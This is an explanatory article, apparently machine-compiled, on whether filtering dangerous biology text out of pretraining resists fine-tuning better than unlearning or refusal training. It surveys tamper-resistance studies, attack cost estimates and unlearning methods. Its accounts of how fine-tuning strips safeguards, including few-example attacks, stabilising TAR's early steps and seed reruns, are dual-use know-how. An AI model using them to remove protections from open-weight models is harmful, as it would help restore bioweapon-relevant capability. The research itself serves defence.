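# Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining resist fine-tuning better than removing it afterwards?

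## What are the two approaches, and why does fine-tuning threaten both?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge from the text its developer trains it on. Some of that text could help a person do serious harm, for example by explaining laboratory techniques that matter for biological weapons. A developer who wants a model without such knowledge can remove the relevant text before training, which researchers call pretraining data filtering, or train on everything and then change the finished model so that it no longer displays the knowledge. The choice matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can train these models further, which is called fine-tuning, to try to bring the knowledge back.

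### How a model acquires knowledge

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and even a mid-sized model has several billion of them. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts each next token in a passage, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Each adjustment is a step, and the passages used for one step are a batch.

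Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large and varied collection of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing, or midtraining, a last phase of pretraining that gives extra weight to high-quality and specialist text. Post-training then teaches a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests, but adds comparatively little knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models acquired most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and adds that such knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it.

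Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records, and an attacker might use the same procedure to train one on papers about pathogens. Fine-tuning can adjust all of the model's weights, or it can leave them unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. The second method, called LoRA, takes less computing power. Fine-tuning uses much less text than pretraining. In the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their own models, each step covered a batch of 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most about 33,000 tokens. A full run of roughly 10,000 steps covered 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of what the models had already processed in pretraining.

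### What changes when the weights are public

A company that offers a model only through its own servers can screen requests and answers with separate filtering software, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights. Users were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have recalled those copies.

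The other controls disappear too. A screening program that ships with an open-weight model is separate software that the user can delete, and the developer gets no record of what people ask the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and publish the altered model for everyone else to use.

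That leaves whatever protection the developer has built into the weights. The need for it is growing because open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

### Three ways to withhold a capability

Pretraining data filtering removes documents or individual tokens about a subject before the model trains on them, so the model's weights hold only what it could learn from the remaining text.

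With post-hoc unlearning, the developer trains the finished model further to erase or disable knowledge it already has. How much of that knowledge stays in the weights depends on how well the method worked.

With refusal training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests, and the knowledge stays in the weights.

Researchers class unlearning and refusal training together as post-hoc safeguards because both begin with a model that has the knowledge. Some methods are hybrids. For example, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in separate modules, which the developer can switch off.

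Fine-tuning threatens each safeguard in a different way. It can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, sometimes by accident when a user trains it on harmless data. If an unlearning method has only blocked the model's access to its knowledge, a little fine-tuning may restore that access. A filtered model has no blocked knowledge to restore, at least if the filter caught everything, but an attacker can teach it the subject from scratch by training it on the missing text.

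Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) noted in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users might restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning, and proposed unlearning as a remedy for closed models. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers can apply unlearning afterwards, before anyone uses the model. With open weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model after any unlearning the developer has done.

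No known method avoids the problem entirely. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome. Tamper resistance is how much modification a safeguard withstands before the capability returns. EleutherAI, the non-profit group that helped build the 6.9-billion-parameter models, distinguishes this in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* from "tamper-robustness", which would mean withstanding any amount of good training data. It does not expect filtering to achieve tamper-robustness.

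### The attacker in the experiments

Most studies of filtering assume a similar attacker. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes someone who has the model's weights and fine-tunes them directly on text from the withheld subject. This attacker needs some computing power and relevant text, but lacks the means to train a comparable model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The released weights make that expense unnecessary.

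These experiments use modest computing power. The attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups: ordinary users, who do not alter weights; skilled developers with one machine and public tools; professional teams; and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. The O'Brien attacks fall somewhere between the skilled developer and the professional team.

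The simulated attacker, though, had unusually good training material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 24,453 documents that Li's team had already gathered and labelled, and EleutherAI notes that the final test questions came from the same body of papers. A real attacker would have to find and sort the material, and would know less precisely what to look for.

Fine-tuning also differs from pasting a relevant paper into the model's prompt, which changes no weights. A filtered model may still be able to use the paper's contents.

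### Harmless subjects as stand-ins

Researchers cannot easily run these experiments on real weapons knowledge, because publishing the data would spread the information they want to contain, and most research models are too small to show a dangerous capability. Instead, they withhold a harmless subject, called a proxy domain, from a model and measure how hard that knowledge is to restore. The withheld subject is also called the forget domain, and everything the model should still know is the retain domain. Researchers usually compare the model with an unfiltered baseline, which has the same design but is trained on all the data.

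The usual test for biology is WMDP-Bio, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark that Li and colleagues built. Academics and technical consultants wrote the four-option multiple-choice questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The whole benchmark, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, cost over $200,000. To stop short of weapons knowledge, each question covers a precursor to hazardous knowledge, a closely related topic or one component of it, and the team removed sensitive material before publication. WMDP-Bio has roughly 1,200 questions on topics such as virology, the history of bioweapons, and viral vectors, which are viruses scientists use to carry genes into cells. One sample question is about which vector works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, a routine concern in gene therapy.

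Li and colleagues argue that a low score on WMDP-Bio suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score does not prove the model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. A model can also raise its score without knowing the answers. Random guessing should yield 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer yields 46%. They had trained their models only until accuracy on the standard test reached about 50%, so this trick could account for nearly all of that score. They responded with two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other language models could all guess from the answer choices alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each possible answer separately, so that the model cannot compare them.

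Medicine is the other common proxy for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses it because the paper's models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities but large enough to learn some medicine. Licensing exams provide ready-made tests, and biology is so closely related to medicine that any unintended loss of other knowledge should show up there. Glarou and Jaggi used the same setup.

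Results from medicine may make filtering look more effective than it is, however, because medicine is a broad field with a vast literature of its own, whereas the knowledge a developer would most want to exclude is narrow. In a survey of the research so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole scientific or engineering fields seems to give durable protection, but that filtering out niche scientific topics does not.

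### The claim, and three reasons for doubt

The argument for filtering is that keeping knowledge out of a model works for longer than suppressing it afterwards. Tse and colleagues write that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* ranks the curation and filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. These statements are backed by experiments such as that of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-hoc safeguards. Rathi and Radford also report a tenfold advantage over a leading unlearning method.

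The sentence from Tse and colleagues is true, but an attacker could do just as well by teaching the model the capability from scratch instead of reactivating it. The claim therefore depends on whether teaching a model something new takes so much more effort than reviving what it once knew that the difference protects anyone.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. After 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored below the unfiltered baseline on WMDP-Bio. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters caught up with its unfiltered counterpart at predicting medical text after only about 100,000 tokens. The two studies differ in model size, subject and measure of success, and any of these could contribute to the different results.

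It is also unclear whether results from text models carry over to other kinds of model. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and can help biologists predict the effects of mutations. Developers often release the weights of these models, and their preferred safeguard has been to filter viral data out of pretraining. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that filtering weakened the models on viral proteins, but that modest fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance.

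Finally, even a large relative advantage may be small in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering of the 6.9-billion-parameter text models for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They place more hope in the scarcity of good training text, which they think could take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert effort to assemble, though they say nobody yet understands well how that effort relates to an attack's success. EleutherAI also hopes that resistance will be enough against people who have little data. But if one better-equipped group restores the capability and publishes the model, people with no data can download it.

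## How is an attacker's effort measured?

Studies of filtering report the size of an attack in steps, tokens or dollars, and the same attack can seem large in one unit and trivial in another. The studies also use different criteria for a successful attack, which matters because a model can match the unfiltered baseline on one test and still trail it on another.

### One attack in six units

In six common units, the fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their 6.9-billion-parameter models had these sizes:

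| Unit | Size of the attack |
|---|---|
| Steps | About 10,000 |
| Unique examples | About 80,000 passages |
| Tokens | 305 million |
| Computation | About 12.6 exaFLOPs |
| Share of pretraining | About 0.055% |
| Price of the computing | About $40 to $50 |

The number of steps doesn't measure how much text went into each update of the weights. According to a comparison of earlier attacks compiled by O'Brien and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps with one example per batch, for at most 3,000 examples. Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 500 steps with up to 128 examples per batch, for at most 64,000. At these maximums, Łucki's attack took six times as many steps but used less than a twentieth as many examples.

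The number of unique examples is the closest measure of how much an attacker has to collect, since reusing a text requires no new data. However, an example can be anything from a short question and answer to several pages of a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues split the papers they trained on into about 80,000 passages and went through them twice, which took 10,000 steps at 16 passages per batch.

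Counting tokens accounts for the length of the text, but not for how relevant it was or how much computation each token took. Larger models need more computation per token. In the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, a model with 3 billion parameters used 4.1 times as much per token as one with 650 million.

### From tokens to dollars

To compare attacks on models of different sizes, researchers count floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ of them. A standard rule of thumb estimates the total for a training run:

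computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The attack above therefore took 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs.

The rule is approximate. It omits some of the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to each other, which would add about 8% here. It also assumes that the software does each calculation only once. In O'Brien and colleagues' own pretraining runs, the measured multiplier was 8.32 instead of 6, mainly because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory. At that rate the attack would take about 17 exaFLOPs. An attacker who uses LoRA needs less computation than the rule predicts.

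Converting operations into money requires two more assumptions, one about the processor's actual speed and one about its rental price. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations of the relevant kind per second, but real training runs fall well short of that. Maiwald and colleagues assume 34% of the maximum and a rental price of $4 an hour. On those figures, 12.6 exaFLOPs takes a little over 10 H100-hours and costs about $42.

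Maiwald's team, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, estimate the cost of the same attack from its running time. In a footnote, they take the 17 hours that O'Brien and colleagues reported on two H200 processors as the total for all four fine-tuning runs, and put one full run at close to 10 H200-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. The original wording is unclear about whether the 17 hours covered all four runs or each one. If each run took that long, the price would be $170, but the estimate from the number of operations supports the lower figure.

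Both figures are prices for running the attack, and they don't show that it restored the capability. Maiwald and colleagues describe 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models still resisted the attack after that many tokens. The claim that an attacker could undo this filtering for less than $100 therefore assumes a recovery that the original experiment did not find, and full recovery may cost more.

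Dollar figures also go out of date as rental prices change, and they usually leave out wages, failed attempts and the cost of obtaining suitable text.

An attacker's effort can be compared with the developer's by expressing the attacker's training tokens as a share of the pretraining tokens. The 305 million tokens were 0.055% of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues trained each model. One pretraining run took about 15,600 H100-hours, which would cost roughly $62,500 at $4 an hour. But the share shrinks whenever a developer trains for longer, even if the attacker's task stays the same. It also depends on which pretraining text is counted. In one experiment by Roland and colleagues, the attacker had about 500,000 tokens on each withheld subject, which was 0.003% of all the text in the pretraining collection but more than 1% of the text on that subject.

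### When does an attack count as a success?

Researchers often count an attack as successful once the fine-tuned model does as well as the unfiltered baseline. Maiwald and colleagues use this recovery threshold, but they test their models only at intervals, usually every 500 steps, so they report the attacker's effort as a range. On one measure, they tested their largest model just four times during fine-tuning, and it caught up with the baseline somewhere between steps 3,000 and 5,000. That took an estimated 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or $47 to $79. Some smaller models had already caught up by the first test, so for those they can give only a maximum.

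Matching the baseline is a sensible threshold for judging what a filter achieved, but it is a poor measure of danger. The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained answered 53% of the full WMDP-Bio test correctly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta of similar size, scored 72%. An attacker who brought a filtered model up to 53% would have regained everything the filter removed, but would still have a weaker model than one already free to download. If the baseline were much more capable, an attacker might obtain something dangerous well before matching it.

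An average can also reach the threshold while parts of the capability lag behind. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models predicted the results of 45 sets of laboratory experiments on viral mutations. After the full 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, some predictions were still worse than the baseline's, by up to 0.136 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the laboratory ranking.

The alternative is to fix the amount of fine-tuning data and measure how much of the withheld knowledge the attacker recovers. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on 512 sequences of text from a withheld subject, about 500,000 tokens, and keep the version that best predicts other text on that subject. They use the same amount for every safeguard and model size, which makes the results easy to compare. This amount represents an attacker with little data, and they expect that someone with much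 more could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. Because the amount is fixed, the test can rank safeguards but can't measure how much fine-tuning it would take to undo one.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure performance by cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the actual next token. Loss is awkward to compare across subjects and models because it falls more and more slowly as training goes on, so the same difference in loss can represent quite different amounts of learning. If loss were proportional to the number of steps raised to the power of −0.1, reducing it from 3.0 to 2.9 would take 40% more steps, while reducing it from 2.0 to 1.9 would take 67% more.

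Their solution is to express loss as an amount of training. While the unfiltered baseline trains, they measure its loss on each subject about 100 times and fit a curve to the results:

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the measurements. Reading the curve backwards, written L⁻¹, gives the step at which the baseline reached a particular loss. The compute ratio of a model M on a subject D is then

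CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(loss of M on D) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on D)

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the fully trained baseline. A ratio of 0.5 means it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training. In a small experiment with children's stories, a model that had never trained on stories about deadlines had a ratio of 0.65 on them.

Most of what helps to predict a story about deadlines is ordinary English, which the model could learn from all the other stories. So the model didn't necessarily know 65% of what there was to know about deadlines, and a filtered model is unlikely to get near the ideal ratio of 0.

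Roland and colleagues hold the attacker's computation fixed and compare a model's compute ratio on the withheld subject before and after fine-tuning. Despite its name, the ratio describes the result of the fine-tuning, not the computation the attacker used.

### How the test changes the answer

A model can improve at predicting virology papers by learning their vocabulary and layout, without learning many facts. Studies that measure loss may therefore detect recovery sooner than studies that test the model with questions. Roland and colleagues reduce this problem by including general scientific papers, prepared in the same way, in every model's training text. A filtered model has then already learned the format of a paper, so any remaining difference should mostly reflect knowledge of virology.

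In protein models the difference was reversed. The largest filtered model of Maiwald and colleagues needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs of fine-tuning to match the baseline at filling in hidden amino acids, but only 4.8 to 7.1 to match it at predicting the effects of mutations. The compute needed also depended on the viruses chosen. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs for proteins from one group of dangerous pathogens and 4.1 to 4.6 for those from a group of bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses.

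Part of a model's score on multiple-choice questions may reflect test-taking skill rather than knowledge, such as always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the rate of random guessing. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, is unlikely to have memorised the answers because its reported knowledge cutoff was before the benchmark came out.

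All three models chose the right answer from the options alone on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If each had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. The stricter multiple-choice test drops the 405 questions, which removes most of the problem. On the remaining 868, the same models would score between 27% and 34% from the options alone.

The team's other version, known as a cloze test, scores each answer separately. The researchers present the question four times, each time with a different answer, and calculate the probability the model assigns to that answer, adjusted for length. The answer with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "both A and C" as an option.

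The unfiltered model scored 53% on the full test, 43% on the stricter multiple-choice version and 36% on the cloze version. Before any fine-tuning, the strongly filtered model scored 40%, 35% and 24%. It seems to have kept a fair amount of the withheld knowledge when judged by the full test, but it did no better than chance on the cloze version. The gap an attacker has to close also varies by test, from about 8 or 9 percentage points on the stricter multiple-choice version to 12 on the cloze version.

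These gaps are several times larger than the statistical noise. On a test of 868 questions, a score of around 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. But once fine-tuning has nearly closed the gap, this noise could make a model appear to match the baseline slightly too early or too late.

Whether an attack seems to work can depend on the kind of test. O'Brien and colleagues tried an attack that alters a model's internal signals while it reads a question, without changing its weights. It was surprisingly effective against filtered models on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. The team suspects that the attack relied on general tricks for choosing among options.

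A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed many biology quizzes, leaving the model with less practice at the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that their biology filter flagged. Both models gained about 2 percentage points on the stricter test, so lack of practice does not explain the gap.

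### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort needed to undo a safeguard. When an attack fails, a different one might still succeed with less effort, so the failure doesn't set a lower limit. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results and think other attacks could probably extract more from their models. In later experiments, they found that a small change to the training schedule made fine-tuning slightly more effective. They also report the average of four runs, two that updated all the weights and two that used LoRA, whereas a real attacker would keep the best model.

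An attack's success depends heavily on settings such as how strongly each training step changes the weights and how long training lasts. Settings that work on one model may barely affect another, or may damage it so badly that it becomes useless. A researcher who attacks two models with the same settings could therefore mistake a poor choice of settings for a strong safeguard. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Casper and colleagues which found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. The best of these defences hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

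TamperBench is a public set of tools meant to make such tests comparable. It provides the same collection of attacks for every model, including harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning that weakens a safeguard by accident, and changes to a model's internal signals. Hossain and colleagues run 40 trials with different settings for almost every combination of model and attack, and a search program uses earlier results to choose the next settings. They run fewer trials for one attack on internal signals because it took too many resources to repeat that often.

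After each trial, they score how fully and convincingly the model answers harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then give it MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They discard any trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% of its original value, and report the highest harmfulness score among the rest. Without this limit, an attack that ruins the model can still look successful. In one case, fine-tuning made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model highly compliant with harmful requests but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that impaired would be of little use to an attacker.

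Their tests of Booster, a defence that trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning has less effect, show how much the strength of the attack matters. Against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful training data, a tuned version of Booster reduced the same Qwen3 model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 whether or not Booster was tuned.

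This kind of search costs more than the dollar estimate for a single run. Repeating the whole 305-million-token attack 40 times would cost about $1,700 at the prices above, though short trial runs would probably be enough to rule out most of the bad settings.

Hossain and colleagues have so far used TamperBench on models that refuse harmful requests, not on models with filtered training data. Their tools could test filtered models too, but the longest fine-tuning run in their search is 1,024 steps, about a tenth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. That may be long enough to remove a model's refusals but far too short to teach a model a subject left out of its training data.

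## How quickly does fine-tuning undo refusal training and unlearning?

Fine-tuning can undo most safeguards added after pretraining within a few dozen steps, and some within a single step. A few unlearning methods from 2026 resist fine-tuning much better, but researchers have tested them only against attackers with very little text on the withheld subject.

### How the methods work

Refusal training shows a model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals and makes those refusals more likely. Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge itself. They use two sets of text, a forget set from the forget domain and a retain set from the retain domain.

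The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises p(x), the probability that the model gives to a passage x. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, by minimising

L = average of log p(x) over the forget set

This loss has no lower limit, so the developer has to stop before the training wrecks the rest of the model. One remedy is to add ordinary training on the retain set, a combination that researchers call gradient difference. Another is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which compares p(x) with p₀(x), the original model's probability for the same passage:

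L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(p(x) / p₀(x)))

Here β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The push to lower p(x) weakens as p(x) falls further below p₀(x).

RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, comes from the same paper by Li and colleagues as the WMDP test. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute for each token. On forget text, it pushes each activation h towards a random vector u, scaled by a constant c. On retain text, it keeps h close to h₀, the activation in the original model:

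L = ‖h − c·u‖² on forget text + λ × ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text

The constant λ balances the two goals. After this training, when the model reads about the forget domain, its later layers receive something close to noise. The weights may still contain the facts, but the model can no longer use them.

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, has no random target. It penalises any similarity in direction between the new activations and the original ones on harmful text:

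L = max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + λ × ‖h − h₀‖ on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles), so the penalty disappears once the new activations are orthogonal to the old ones.

Latent adversarial training builds an attack into each training step. An algorithm searches for a small change δ to the activations that brings out the unwanted behaviour, and the developer then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well in spite of it:

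minimise over θ: average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ)]

The constant ε limits the size of the change. Developers can combine this method with others, including RMU.

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, simulates an attack on the weights instead. In each round of training, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe an objective of this form:

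L = average over simulated attacks of L_TR(θ after the attack) + λ × L_retain

L_TR is lower when the attacked copy more strongly prefers refusals over harmful answers. L_retain combines the ordinary training loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the activations away from the original model's. When Kuo and colleagues trained models this way, each simulated attack lasted only 4 to 16 steps, but a real attacker can fine-tune for thousands.

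### Early claims and how they failed

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples could remove the refusals of GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model (reported in Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*). The model already had the dangerous knowledge, so the fine-tuning did not have to teach it.

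Fine-tuning can also quickly reverse unlearning, which was supposed to be harder to undo than refusal training because it targets the knowledge itself. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reported that fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. Those examples cannot have taught the model biology, so RMU must have left much of the knowledge in the weights.

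TAR was a response to this weakness. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that TAR was the first method to withstand its tests, and claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The tests included 28 attacks, most of which were fine-tuning with different settings.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three of those attacks on the model that Tamirisa's team had released. Using the original code, they ran each 1,000-step attack five times, changing only the random seed. The original results fell within the range they observed, but the best run of each attack raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio from about 25% to more than 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. An attacker could therefore have beaten the defence by repeating an attack a few times.

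Some attacks had failed, apparently because TAR made the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, so the weights changed too much and the model's performance collapsed. When Qi and colleagues steadied those steps, fine-tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. It also worked when they trained only on the retain set, the harmless biology papers that TAR was meant to leave alone. With an earlier version of the model, putting the test questions into its usual chat format raised accuracy from chance to above 45% without any fine-tuning.

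RepNoise, another defence in the same study, pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Its inventors reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues largely restored the harmful behaviour by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

These reruns are strong evidence against the two defences because their conditions were close to those in which the inventors had claimed success. They are also a reason to be cautious about newer methods that only their inventors have attacked.

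### Sixteen steps or fewer

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison, applying eight unlearning methods to Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and attacking the resulting models in several ways, including fine-tuning. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after the most effective of six kinds of tampering, and a score for conversation quality before tampering.

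| Method | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after best attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking was best at removing the knowledge without harming the model, but the strongest attack restored nearly all of it. Latent adversarial training did not make RMU more durable in this test. For six of the eight methods, one training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

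TAR was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. But this resistance has little practical value, because the model often struggled to write fluently even before it was attacked, which makes it useless to legitimate users.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps of fine-tuning each defence withstood. They fine-tuned models based on Llama 3.1 8B on some WMDP-Bio questions and counted the steps until accuracy on others passed 60%. They repeated this at five learning rates, which set how strongly each step changes the weights. At the highest rate, RMU and circuit breaking each lasted about 23 steps, NPO about 46 and TAR about 66.

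They also attacked a model with no unlearning. It started at 48% and took 10 steps to pass 60%, so some of the improvement in every model probably came from practice with the questions rather than from recovered knowledge. Compared with this model, RMU and circuit breaking each added about 13 steps to the attack, and TAR added about 56.

The learning rate mattered more than the choice of defence. At the lowest rate, fine-tuning seemed to have almost no effect on the model protected by TAR, which had an accuracy of 31% after 510 steps.

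Refusal-based versions of these defences have done no better. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct hardened with circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR. For every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while largely preserving general ability. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18% before any attack. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93 for harmfulness, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

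### The strongest case for unlearning

Newer work tries to explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse, and to design methods that avoid the cause. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, analysed how the activations of Llama 3.1 8B vary between texts. Most of the variation lies along a few directions, the dominant components, which seem to represent broad features that many texts share. Many minor components account for the rest, including details specific to a passage.

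They found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of that change. A simplified mathematical model gives the share that an attack reverses in component k after T steps as

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. If one component has a hundred times the variance of another, an attack that has reversed 90% of the change along the first will have reversed only about 2% along the second.

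Minor component unlearning (MCU) subtracts the average activation direction and the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, so the training has to act mainly on the minor components. The best version combines MCU with MLP Breaking and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR). MLP Breaking resembles circuit breaking but acts on the parts of each layer where researchers believe models store facts. CIR removes widely shared directions from each weight update.

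Xiao and colleagues tested it using Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts design. They made the model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.0% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity. The table shows the results, including those for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an alternative to MCU that looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss.

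| Subject and method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 25.9% | 31.4% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

These results are much better than RMU's, with little loss of general ability. The MCU version's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.1% to 64.5% after unlearning biology. CIR accounts for much of the improvement. In biology, MLP Breaking alone ended at 58.8% after the attack. Adding CIR lowered that to 29.7%, and adding MCU lowered it further to 26.4%. Without CIR, MCU made little difference to RMU or MLP Breaking in biology.

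SAM did better than MCU in cybersecurity, so it is hard to say which is better overall. The biology set has only 144 questions, so a fifth of it is about 29, and a gap of two or three points on so few questions means little. The gap between these methods and RMU is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack that uses the original model, fine-tuning the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. The MCU version's biology score rose only from 23.9% to 28.0%. This is a demanding test of the method, although a real attacker who had the original model would use it directly.

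The main weakness of this evidence is that the attack was small. The biology forget set has three short sentences for each question, so the attacker trained on about 345 sentences, 100 times each. At 25 tokens a sentence, that is less than 10,000 tokens of unique text and less than a million in total. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens. The results show that training on a little related text doesn't bring back the other facts, but the model might not resist training on thousands of virology papers.

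Other recent tests have used small budgets too:

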